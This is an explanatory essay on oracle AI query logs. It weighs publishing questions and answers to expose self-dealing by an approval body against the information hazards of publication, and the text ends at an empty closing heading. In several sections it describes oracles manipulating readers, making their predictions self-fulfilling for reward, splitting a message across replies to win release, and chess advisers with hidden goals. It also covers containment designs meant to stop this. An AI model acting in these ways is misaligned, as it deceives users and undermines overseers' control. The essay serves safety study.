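# Oracle AI Query Logs: Publishing Them as a Check on Power, Withholding Them to Contain Dangerous Answers

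## What an oracle, its approval body and its query log are

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machinery. A person reads its answer and decides what to do next. Researchers who study how people might keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves took up the design because a system that only answers questions looks easier to contain than one that acts on its own. But containing the machine doesn't constrain the people who control it. If it is good enough, whoever decides which questions it gets and who reads the answers holds a great deal of power.

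A familiar remedy for power of this sort is publicity, which here would mean keeping a log of what people asked and what the oracle answered, and letting everyone read it. But an oracle that could explain how to cure a disease could presumably also explain how to cause one, and a public log would make that explanation available to every reader.

### The oracle

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and later papers repeat this definition with small changes. Bostrom kept to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an oracle might take questions in ordinary language and return text, or might return only a yes or a no. He normally meant a machine with superhuman ability across all subjects, though he granted that a pocket calculator is already an oracle for arithmetic.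 *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) points out that the word is also used in a weaker sense, for a component that a larger system queries for one kind of task. The concern about power arises with general-purpose oracles.

Bostrom saw two advantages in the design. Every method of confinement, physical or informational, can be applied to an oracle, and it can have the fairly simple goal of giving truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise leaving the world alone. Its builders might let it work only from a stored snapshot of the internet, for a fixed number of computing steps, and might reset it after each question so that it has no reason to steer people toward easier ones. Armstrong was more cautious in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*. He thought oracles were not particularly safe, since people remain open to traps and social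 engineering, but still strictly safer than AIs that aren't restricted to answering questions. Much of the technical work since then concerns oracles that manipulate their readers through their answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to guard against this, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle. A query log is mainly a defence against a different failure, in which the machine works as its builders intended but the people in charge misuse it.

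In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies should stop racing to build agents, systems that plan and act by themselves, and proposed a "Scientist AI", whose design they call similar to the earlier oracles. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true. The inference machine has no lasting goals and carries nothing over from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could still misuse the system by asking for a bioweapon or for propaganda to swing an election. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out each reply. The proposed safeguard is to have the system estimate the probability that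 a question or an answer will do harm, and withhold the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that technical measures will not be enough without law and international agreements, which seems right, because somebody has to choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm.

Nobody has built a superintelligent oracle, but AI systems in 2026 already produce answers that their developers withhold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a ledger of such findings.

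### Why answers leave the operator powerful

Bostrom compared the oracle, which only talks, with two bolder designs: the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. An oracle's owner can still get a command carried out by asking for the easiest way to do it and following the instructions, or can ask for the source code of a genie. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes Bostrom's conclusion that each type can more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people might control them rather than in what they ultimately make possible.

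Even an oracle that answers only yes or no can give its users power in this way. Bostrom imagined asking it whether the first binary digit of a genie's code is a zero, then the second, and so on. A one-megabyte program has eight million binary digits, so this would take 8,000 years at 1,000 questions a year, though an oracle that writes whole pages might need only one question.

Bostrom's table comparing the designs lists the oracle as a source of great power that might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow world domination. It also lists the oracle's limited protection against foolish use. The table doesn't label these features as drawbacks, but his text treats them as dangers, because the operator might be corrupt or unwise and could misuse even an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended. For this reason he declined to call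 the oracle the safest design. A sovereign's builders could, at least in principle, give it aims that favour no person or group and make it resist anyone who tried to change them. But nobody can box a sovereign, and its builders would have to get it right the first time. Anyone who finds that unacceptable, as many people would, is left with an oracle and has to restrain its operator by ordinary human means.

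The case for watching an oracle's operator holds even if the machine is a good deal weaker than the one Bostrom had in mind. Brenner (2026), writing about national security in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even the most capable AI will face limits on what it can predict and will not replace strategic judgement. He may well be right about events such as surprise attacks, but a good part of an oracle's value would lie outside forecasting, in proofs, designs and the discovery of software flaws. And an operator who wants to get rich or stay in office only needs to know somewhat more than everyone else.

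### The approval body

In a note to the same chapter, Bostrom considered an oracle that accepts questions only from a designated authority. He noted that the authority might become corrupt or that a third party might blackmail it. An approval body is an authority of this kind. It decides which questions people may put to the oracle and who receives the answers. Its members could be officials, scientists, judges or company directors, and technicians can run the oracle on their instructions.

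Such a body is meant to make the choice of questions wiser. Bostrom wrote in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI* that a wise asker could use questions to make later steps safer, while an unwise one might ask dangerous questions. The body can reject dangerous questions and require several people to agree before anyone asks anything. That protection is limited, because members with a common interest, such as keeping their posts, can agree on a dishonest question as easily as on an honest one. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 15*, one reader compared shared control to a nuclear trigger that several people must work together, and wondered how anyone could know that everyone holding a key is honest.

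Self-dealing is when members of the approval body or their allies use the oracle for their own gain or power. A harm filter like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would stop some self-dealing but probably let through much more, because a tip about next month's copper price does not cause the kind of harm that a test for catastrophe measures. Whether a use is improper often depends on who gets the answer and what that person owns, and the text of the question and answer may not show either.

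### The query log

The query log records each question, who asked it, the decision and its reasons, the answer, its recipients and the times. Bostrom came close to this idea twice. He remarked that the protocol for choosing questions, ordering them and passing on the answers could be very important. Elsewhere in the book, he recommended a "flight recorder" that would store a complete trace of an AI's activity, including the exact timing of its programmers' keyboard input, on a medium that nobody can overwrite. Engineers would use that recorder to find out what the machine did, whereas a query log lets outsiders find out what the oracle's keepers did.

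An entry should first name the person who submitted the question and anyone that person was acting for. A member who wants an answer for private use probably won't submit the question in person, so recording only the intermediary's name is of little use.

The entry next gives the question in its exact words, with any material supplied alongside it. A summary is not enough, because "a question about grid resilience" could describe a request for the weakest points of a country's power network or for the likely profits of the firms that repair it. With a Scientist AI, the entry would also have to include the candidate answer, since readers cannot interpret a returned probability of 0.93 without knowing what it refers to.

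The decision field records each member's vote, the name of anyone who stood aside, and any change the body made to the question's wording. The log should include refused questions as well as approved ones, because members can serve their own interests by refusing a rival's question or one about their own conduct, and a log of approvals alone would not show this.

The reasons explain why the body allowed or refused the question and why it kept anything secret. Reasons for approval are most useful if the body writes them before it sees the answer, because afterwards it can tailor them to the answer. Reasons for secrecy are harder to write in advance, because the danger may become apparent only in the answer. The log should therefore show when the body wrote each reason.

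The log also includes the complete answer, which may be the only field that shows what a question was for. For example, a long survey of shipping routes could contain one paragraph worth a fortune to a grain trader.

The list of recipients should cover everyone who read the answer, including staff and the approval body's members. It reveals a kind of self-dealing not visible in the other fields, where the question and answer were both proper but one member's ally read the answer a week before anyone else.

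The log needs to record when each question was submitted, when the body decided on it, when the oracle answered, and when each delivery of the answer took place. An outsider can use these times as evidence by comparing them with a record of trades or votes. The times also show the order of the entries, which matters when a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to something the body would never have approved as a whole, such as a program that someone extracts digit by digit.

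A sealed entry is a log entry whose content the body can still read but withholds from the public, temporarily or indefinitely. In the simplest arrangement, the body decides what to seal, so the same people control the questions, the answers and what everyone else may know of either.

### Where the two aims collide

The question, the answer and the reasons are the log fields that help outsiders most in detecting self-dealing, but they are often also the most likely to teach a reader how to do harm. Without them, the log shows only the asker, the vote, and some names and times. A reader might suspect favouritism from these but could seldom prove it. Names can also be hazardous if a thief could use them to find who holds a dangerous answer.

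Suppose an approval body seals a log entry in which a veterinary laboratory asked which mutations would let a livestock virus spread among people. Few would object. Suppose the body also seals an entry in which its own secretariat asked which arguments would sway each legislator about to vote on the body's renewal, citing the risk of large-scale manipulation. That risk is real, and Bengio and colleagues include persuasive narratives for large-scale manipulation among the misuses they fear. But publishing the second entry would also expose the members' self-dealing, through the same passage that a propagandist would want to copy.

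The running example is an invented body of nine members that approves 1,000 queries a year. It publishes 960 log entries in full and seals 40 as hazardous. Unknown to the public, 5 of the 40 serve the members themselves. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has run such a body, so there are no data to estimate how often one would cheat.

An outsider who reads all 960 published entries finds nothing wrong, because the members have put their own five queries among the 40 sealed ones. Those five are half of one percent of the year's queries but an eighth of the sealed ones. Publishing all 40 would expose them but would also release the other 35, seven dangerous entries for every abuse caught. Keeping all 40 sealed protects the public from the dangerous entries but also hides the members' abuse. Asking the body to separate the two groups does not help, because its members mixed them in the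 first place.

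## How a published log deters and exposes self-dealing

If the body in the running example had published all 1,000 entries, anyone could have read its members' five private queries, but someone would still have had to notice them. Each form of self-dealing shows up in a different part of an entry, and often only one kind of reader knows enough to spot it.

### What each abuse leaves in the log

The simplest form of self-dealing is asking a question to profit from the answer. Suppose a member gets a cousin to ask which of two drug companies will win a patent case, hears the answer on Monday and buys shares on Tuesday. The question looks like ordinary legal research, and the log exposes the scheme only to someone who can compare the recipients and delivery times with share trades. That requires brokers' records, which a financial regulator can demand but a newspaper reader can't. Publication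 therefore helps mainly by showing the regulator where to look, or by prompting a journalist to ask why a member's cousin got the answer.

An ordinary reader can more easily recognize questions about keeping or seizing power, often from the wording and the answer alone. If a member asked for a list of army officers who would obey an unlawful order, a reader would see the problem without needing brokers' records. But a careful member would split that request up, asking about promotions in the officer corps one week and about the units stationed near the capital a month later. An opposition politician or a reporter would then have to use the askers' names and the dates to connect the entries.

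A body can also help its members by refusing questions. If an opposition party asks to have the oracle check the government's budget figures and the body refuses, the party may not know, without a published log, that the body approved nearly the same question from the governing party a month earlier. Anyone could see the unequal treatment by comparing the decisions and reasons in the two entries. The refused party has the strongest motive to look, and researchers could count a year's refusals by the asker's affiliation.

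The published log records who received each answer and when, so it shows whether the body gave an answer to its allies first. If a friendly trading house receives a harvest forecast on the 3rd of the month and everyone else receives it on the 10th, the trading house's competitors will see the week's head start and know how valuable it was. The log won't show a member passing on the forecast privately over dinner, but an investigator can still ask why the trading house bought wheat before the official delivery time.

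Members can seal an entry to hide any of these. When they do, the fields that matter are the reasons given for secrecy and the votes on it. The public might notice that the body seals more entries before elections, or that the same member always proposes the seal. But only someone with access to the sealed content could show that a claim of hazard was false.

### When the threat of exposure is strong enough

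Suppose a member would gain g from a dishonest query and lose L if caught. L covers the job, any fine or prison term, the damage to reputation and the return of the gain itself. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected loss is pL, and the threat of exposure deters the member when

pL > g.

Three things have to happen before the log catches anyone. The query has to enter the log, an outsider has to be able to read the entry in time to act on it, and a reader has to recognize it as self-serving. So p is a product:

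p = (chance of logging) × (chance of timely disclosure) × (chance of recognition),

where the chance of disclosure applies to queries that entered the log, and the chance of recognition to entries that outsiders could read in time.

If the gain is $1 million and the loss is $5 million, the threat works only when p is above 0.2. The chances in this table are invented. The low chance of disclosure for a sealed entry is based on outsiders eventually reading only 2 of the year's 40 sealed entries.

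| Case | Logging | Timely disclosure | Recognition | p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry published promptly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.513 | $2,565,000 |
| Entry sealed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.029 | $142,500 |
| Purpose well disguised | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.086 | $427,500 |
| Query probably kept off the log | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.108 | $540,000 |

Prompt publication deters the member by a wide margin. In the other cases, one low probability removes most of the expected loss, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. Heavier penalties are a poor substitute, because deterring a member who can count on a seal would require L to exceed $35 million, more than most people have to lose.

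The member can also choose among these cases. A member who can have an entry sealed can avoid even well-trained readers of the published log, and a strict rule on sealing doesn't stop someone who can run a private copy of the oracle. The p that matters is therefore the lowest one the member can arrange, and an average over all queries will look much more reassuring than it should.

Timing affects L as well as p. If an entry comes out after the member has retired, there is no job left to lose, and the period for bringing charges may have run out. A permanent log raises L, because after a scandal in a member's sixth year, reporters would go back through the first five. Each dishonest entry on record therefore adds to what the member could lose from one discovery.

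The condition assumes that members weigh the odds, so deterrence depends on each member's own estimate of p. Even a log that would catch most abuse will not deter a member who believes no one reads it.

### The Brooklyn wiretaps

In a New York criminal case, an official went ahead even though L was large. Tara Lenich, a senior prosecutor in Brooklyn, tapped the phones of a colleague and of a police detective with whom she was having an affair, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Prosecutors alleged that she cut copies of judges' signatures out of legal documents and taped them onto orders she had forged. According to DNAinfo (2017), the forged orders went to AT&T and Verizon, with a new authorization every month. Newsday counted 24 forged authorizations of thirty days each.

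The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reported in *Former Brooklyn Assistant District Attorney Sentenced for Illegal Wiretapping Scheme* (2018) that the wiretapping lasted nearly 18 months, from about June 2015 to November 2016. An earlier press account, often repeated, put it at about a year. Lenich also forged search warrants to obtain text messages. She told her colleagues she was running a highly sensitive, confidential investigation. She pleaded guilty in 2017, and a federal judge sentenced her to a year and a day in prison.

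She faced up to ten years in prison when prosecutors charged her, Newsday reported, and as a prosecutor, she would have known roughly what she was risking. She most likely went ahead because she thought the chance of discovery was close to zero, and nobody discovered what she was doing for a year and a half.

The secrecy that served honest investigations also kept that chance low. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes how American courts often seal surveillance orders, sometimes indefinitely, and forbid companies to tell the customer. Courts have good reasons to do this, since a suspect who knows about a wiretap will stop talking. But it also keeps the people with the most cause to object from knowing about the order. No judge had issued Lenich's orders. If courts had published a list of genuine orders, even without names, the phone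 companies could have checked hers against it.

One prosecutor's crime can't show how common such abuse is, but her cover story could also be used with an oracle. Colleagues who are told a matter is confidential are supposed to stop asking about it, and an approval body's staff would have the same duty once an entry was sealed. In their design for accountable surveillance, Frankle and colleagues treat law enforcement agencies as potentially malicious, and they cite this case as a reason. They concede that technology alone can't force a log to match what happened, and an oracle's keepers might likewise run queries without logging them.

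### When the prize is power itself

Lenich could expect the courts to outlast her, but people who use an oracle to take over a government may not have to worry about the courts surviving them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a state. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk, and AI systems could take over much of their work. The main risks in the report are AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into a system, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities that would help a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Exclusive access is the risk most relevant to an approval body, which controls access. The report's proposed remedies include more transparency about what the most capable systems can do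 and how their owners use them, and access for several parties, so that no group builds up a secret lead.

These arguments concern a danger that has not yet occurred, and how soon AI could replace a coup's human helpers is open to dispute. But they show a limit of the deterrence condition. For someone who hopes to rule a country, g is larger than almost any penalty, and if the plan succeeds, L falls to zero because the winners will control the courts.

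Publication can still serve as a warning, but only if the entry comes out before the takeover. Legislators, judges and army officers who read it while the plan is in preparation can refuse to go along.

### The argument for publicity

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that publicity restrains officials. He devoted a chapter to the idea in an essay on the procedure of political assemblies, later printed in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*. He reasoned that the more temptations an office brings, the stronger the motives its holder needs to resist them, and he thought no motive was as constant as the public's watchfulness. The chapter includes the line "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy", which is reproduced on WIST, an online collection of quotations. Bentham wanted assemblies to publish the text of every motion, the arguments for and against it, the votes with the voters'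 names, and the reports behind the decision. Adding the answer and its recipients would make this record close to a query log. He allowed exceptions, including cases where publicity would help an enemy.

Bentham could be too hopeful about publicity. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* opens with Bentham's claim that tyranny would vanish from the earth if it were sufficiently known, but plenty of tyrannies have been very well known. Knowledge raises p, the chance of detection, but someone must also be able to impose L, the penalty.

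Four years after Bentham's essay, Immanuel Kant proposed a moral test under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a smaller neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state can't announce its rule, because the small states would unite against it. A rule that lets members use the oracle to secure their own reappointment fails the same test, because whoever appoints them would stop it if the members announced it.

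*Publicity* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that passing the publicity test does not prove a rule just. It also explains that the test applies to rules, so particular acts can still be kept secret. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, for example, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. An approval body could likewise publish its rule for sealing instructions for making epidemic diseases while keeping the instructions secret.

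The test is only whether a rule could survive publication, and a dishonest body will always claim that its rules could. The entry cites the philosopher David Luban's practical answer that officials are more likely to make policies that can withstand publicity if publicity is likely. A published log makes publicity likely. The entry also notes, as an awkward feature of Kant's examples, that a sufficiently powerful despot can announce almost any rule without spoiling the plan, so the more power someone has, the more of their rules pass the test. An approval body that nobody can dismiss would be in the same position and could publish its self-dealing without much fear.

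The sharpest opposition came from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that an act may be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. He added that people should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret. A wise approval body might reason this way and keep quiet about a question that the public would misunderstand. But a corrupt body would disclose just as little, so outsiders could not tell the two apart.

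In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that publicity requires officials to make public the reasons for what they do and the information citizens need to assess those reasons. They accept some secrets, provided that the case for keeping them is itself open to public argument. For a query log, this means that the body sealing an entry would have to state the kind of danger and the published rule it is applying, not just label the entry "hazardous".

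### Whether publication makes for worse questions

The strongest reply to all this comes from an economics paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005). In its model, openness sometimes harms the public purely through its effect on the person being observed, even when no outsider misuses the published information. That person has no chance to steal anything and wants only to look competent.

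His worked example has two equally likely states of the world, 0 and 1. The agent receives a private signal about the state and then chooses 0 or 1. A choice that matches the state is a success. Half of all agents are able and the other half are less able. Less able agents get a signal no better than a coin toss. Able agents always get the right signal when the state is 1, but their signal is also a coin toss when the state is 0. A signal of 1 therefore raises the chance that the agent is able from 1/2 to 3/5, while a signal of 0 lowers it to 1/3.

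Suppose first that the employer sees only whether the choice succeeded. If agents follow their signals, success raises the employer's belief in the agent's ability to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's text gives 2/5 for failure, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect his argument.) The agent wants to succeed, so it does best by following the signal, and the choice is right 5/8 of the time.

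If the employer could also see the choice and agents still followed their signals, the employer would give an agent who chose 1 a 2/3 probability of being able when the state turned out to be 1, and 1/2 when it turned out to be 0. An agent who chose 0 would get 0 and 1/2 in the same two states. Choosing 1 never looks worse and sometimes looks much better, so an agent with a signal of 0 will choose 1 anyway. Once every agent chooses 1, the success rate falls to 1/2 and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

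Openness doesn't always lead to conformity. Prat derives a condition under which agents keep following their signals even when others can see their actions. Openness then helps because it makes their ability easier to judge. Agents conform when one signal is much better news about ability than the other.

This objection doesn't apply to checking for theft. Prat himself cites Bengt Holmström's 1979 finding that more information about an agent never hurts the employer when the problem is the agent's hidden misconduct or lack of effort. Self-dealing is a problem of that kind. Holmström's result assumes that the employer can tie rewards and penalties to what it observes, which the public can do only roughly with an approval body. Even so, an official seeking private gain is very different from Prat's agent, who has no private gain in view.

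The objection is stronger when applied to the body's honest work. Members who care about their reputations might favour questions that clever people are expected to ask. If readers take questions about fusion power as a sign of ability, a member with a private hunch about faulty drainage pipes may not ask about them. Members might also reject an odd question because approving it would look foolish. The public would get a less corrupt approval body but a less useful oracle, and would never learn which questions members had been too embarrassed to ask.

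How much of this happens depends on what readers can see besides the question. Prat shows that the easier it is to observe consequences, the more openness about actions an employer can safely allow, because fear of visible failure discourages conformity. A query log has an advantage over committee minutes here because it shows the answer next to the question. If the dull question about drainage reveals a defect under half a city, the member who asked it looks good. The log gives little protection against conformity when a question takes years to prove useful.

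Prat concludes that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences are visible, and he gives the example of Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. For an oracle, this is a good reason to withhold each question until it can be published with its answer. Waiting any longer is riskier, because a reader who must judge a question by its long-run results may be too late to stop a member who is using the oracle to stay in power. Central bank transcripts offer some evidence of how officials behave when they know their words will eventually be published.

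## Why some answers, and some questions, are dangerous to publish

Prat's argument against openness holds even if every reader of the log is harmless, but some readers won't be. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One of his classifications sorts these hazards by the form in which the information reaches people. Three of its six forms correspond to things a reader can learn from a log entry: what the oracle answered, what somebody thought worth asking, and that an answer exists.

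### Three leaks from one entry

Most obviously, a published answer can reveal dangerous information. Bostrom used the term data hazard for specific details that create a risk, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. If an agricultural institute asked how a crop disease might come to resist every available treatment, a full answer would help the institute prepare, but publishing it would also help anyone who wanted to ruin a harvest.

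*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group copied published methods and built a crude laboratory, but the attack it planned never happened. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that scientific papers seldom convey practical laboratory know-how, and that this gap may be an important barrier to misuse. An oracle could supply that know-how in its replies to follow-up questions, so its published answers might be more dangerous than journal articles on the same subject.

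The question can do harm even if the body deletes the answer. Someone planning an attack has to choose among countless methods, and drawing attention to the most potent ones can help them even if every fact is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Suppose a ministry asks whether the failure of one particular component could black out half the country. A reader who sees only the question still learns which component worries the experts. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of attention prompting a weapons programme without anyone having to publish a method. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme.

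Publishing refused questions leaks information in the same way, because a log with the exact wording of each question the body thought too dangerous to answer gives readers a list of questions to ask another AI system.

Finally, the log can reveal that an answer exists. Bostrom observed that demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to repeat it. He treated this as a kind of idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Suppose a code-breaking agency gets nothing useful from the oracle for two years, and then the log shows a forty-page sealed answer. A rival agency could reasonably conclude that a method exists and assign its best mathematicians to find it. The first agency's head start may be short, since outsiders needed only two months to reconstruct a set of quantum circuits that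 their discoverers had withheld.

The body can stop the first leak by deleting the answer, and the second by deleting the question as well. To stop the third, it would have to leave the entry out of the log, and then outsiders could not tell a query that was legitimately kept secret from one that was never logged.

Entries can also be hazardous in combination. Lewis and colleagues compare many biological risks to a puzzle, in which each piece of information becomes more dangerous as more of the other pieces become known, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous. An entry that is harmless now might therefore complete a puzzle months later. They add that information can become more hazardous as the techniques for using it get cheaper. The body can't take back a published answer when this happens, though it can reconsider a seal.

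### Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle's answer can do damage even when no reader is malicious. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and business partners lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the prediction. Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If the system predicts a share's price next week, people will trade on the prediction, and their trades may move the price away from it.

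An oracle rewarded for accuracy can earn more reward by making its predictions come true. Everitt and colleagues represent the situation as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. One arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people react to the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the oracle's reward, because the oracle is rewarded when its answer turns out correct. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, and the state of the world meets this condition. They acknowledge that their method assumes perfect rationality and can overestimate incentives, because a diagram may allow an incentive that the actual probabilities don't produce.

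A simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how large the effect could be. They invented 26 companies, each with a profit m that it would earn if nobody heard the oracle's prediction. If people did hear a prediction o, investors and consumers reacted, and the company earned

actual profit = 0.7m + 0.6o.

If m is 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. If the oracle predicts 10.5, the company earns 10.5. An oracle scored on predictions that people read would get a perfect score by inflating this company's profit by three quarters. The 0.6 reflects a whole market's reaction. If only the nine members of the approval body read the prediction, it would probably move the profit much less, and the oracle would have less to gain from influencing the profit.

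The same applies to an oracle rewarded for some other effect on its readers, such as winning their approval or persuading them to release it. Manipulating nine officials who can compare notes is harder than finding one gullible and well-funded person among millions. But a wide readership also includes experts who might spot the manipulation. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this with chess advisers whose hidden goal is to make the player lose. Such an adviser would have to suggest moves that look good to a human but turn out badly a few moves later, and it would lose its influence if the player saw through the plan too soon. Nobody knows whether the additional potential victims or the additional critics that publication brings would matter more.

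### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove the motive for manipulation. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random event decides whether anyone will see it.
3. In most cases, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer.
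4. Occasionally, the random event is an "erasure", and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

The reward must be one that the oracle maximizes by giving its honest expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², has this property, where F is the true result and o is the answer. Write μ for the average value of F when an erasure occurs. The expected reward in that case is

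−(variance of F) − (μ − o)².

The oracle can't affect the variance, so its best choice is o = μ, which predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Everitt and colleagues explain that whenever this oracle has an incentive to influence the world, its answer stays hidden, so it lacks the ability to do so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on their 26 companies. Its error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for those that people read. A fully trained oracle would predict 25 for the most profitable company, which would then earn 32.5.

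This design suits a query log well because the number of readers no longer affects the oracle's incentives. The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it has no more reason to manipulate a million readers than nine. This holds only if the automatic scoring can't be manipulated. The design also doesn't protect the company in the bankruptcy example, because an honest forecast of trouble can frighten investors as much as a dishonest one. The log should carry a warning that each forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it.

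An erased answer has to stay out of the log. If one answer in a hundred were erased, the body in the running example would lose about ten of its 1,000 answers a year. It also couldn't ask those questions again, because the first oracle might predict that people would read the second oracle's answer and take that into account in its own prediction. The log would help outsiders enforce this rule, since a repeated question would appear twice. But dishonest members could read an answer and claim it had been erased, so outsiders would need evidence that the random draw was fair and that the answer stayed hidden.

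The design also suits only some questions. Operators who ask whether a medical treatment works must be willing to test it whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle will have no incentive to answer well.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle is safe for a simpler reason: it can't say much. The operators draw up a list of permitted answers. They might estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and then allow only shorter answers. The oracle picks an answer from the list, people act on it, and the operators score the result before they ask anything else. The reward depends on that answer alone, because an oracle that optimized for later rewards could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking replies.

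Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes ten binary digits to express. If the operators trust messages of only five digits, they might ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when someone read the whole message.

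Publishing the questions reveals more than publishing short answers, which contain little information. If somebody asks whether a named method would defeat a named defence and the oracle answers "yes", almost all the useful information is in the question. The log would also have to include the list of permitted answers, since "option 4" is meaningless without it.

The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, so self-fulfilling predictions can still raise its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. A question may pass this test when few people read the answer but fail when many do. If the oracle tells nine people which share will rise most this week, their purchases may not matter, but if it tells a million, their purchases may turn an ordinary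 share into the winner. A body that plans to publish should therefore judge the question as if the whole public will read the answer, or withhold the answer until it has scored the oracle.

Neither design makes an accurate answer less dangerous if an attacker gets it. A truthful account of a dangerous pathogen is just as useful to the attacker whatever reward the oracle received for it.

### Estimating the harm of publication

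A body deciding whether to seal an entry needs some way to compare dangers. A rough estimate of the expected harm from publishing is

H = m × D × T.

Here m is the yearly chance that somebody misuses the answer because of its publication, and D is the damage from the misuse. T is the number of years until others would have found the answer anyway or defences would be ready, whichever comes first. After that, publication adds little danger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists independent discovery and the possibility of an adequate defence among the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

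Suppose the oracle finds a flaw in widely used payment software. The manufacturer needs three months to write a fix and get it installed, and others would take a year to find the flaw, so T is the shorter time, three months. Suppose it also answers a question about how a pathogen could evade existing vaccines. Others would need ten years to work this out, and new vaccines would take fifteen, so T is ten years. All these numbers are invented.

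| Entry | m, per year | D | T, in years | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, before the repair | 0.8 | $100 million | 0.25 | $20 million |
| Software flaw, after the repair | 0.8 | $100 million | 0 | $0 |
| Pathogen answer | 0.001 | $10 trillion | 10 | $100 billion |

The pathogen answer is 5,000 times as hazardous as the software flaw, although it is 800 times less likely to be misused in any one year. Waiting three months removes all of the software flaw's hazard, which is why security researchers commonly agree on a disclosure window with the manufacturer. The same wait removes only 2.5 percent of the pathogen answer's hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe found that people debating the publication of AI research had borrowed their ideas from software security, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. They warned against assuming the same of AI research, and an oracle's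 log would contain answers from every field.

The value of T also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled people, the body can publish an easily found answer, because those people probably have it already or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never have found even an easy answer on their own.

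The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate. The RAND working paper avoids precise figures by scoring likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and looking up the recommendation in a grid. For a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, the recommendation is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. But the paper warns that such grids mislead for rare and severe events, because chances of 0.01 percent and 1 percent can fall into the same band. In the pathogen example, those chances give expected harms of $10 billion and $1 trillion. The paper therefore recommends special care with these cases, including calculating expected value directly. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty usually calls for caution, since underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

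### The case against withholding

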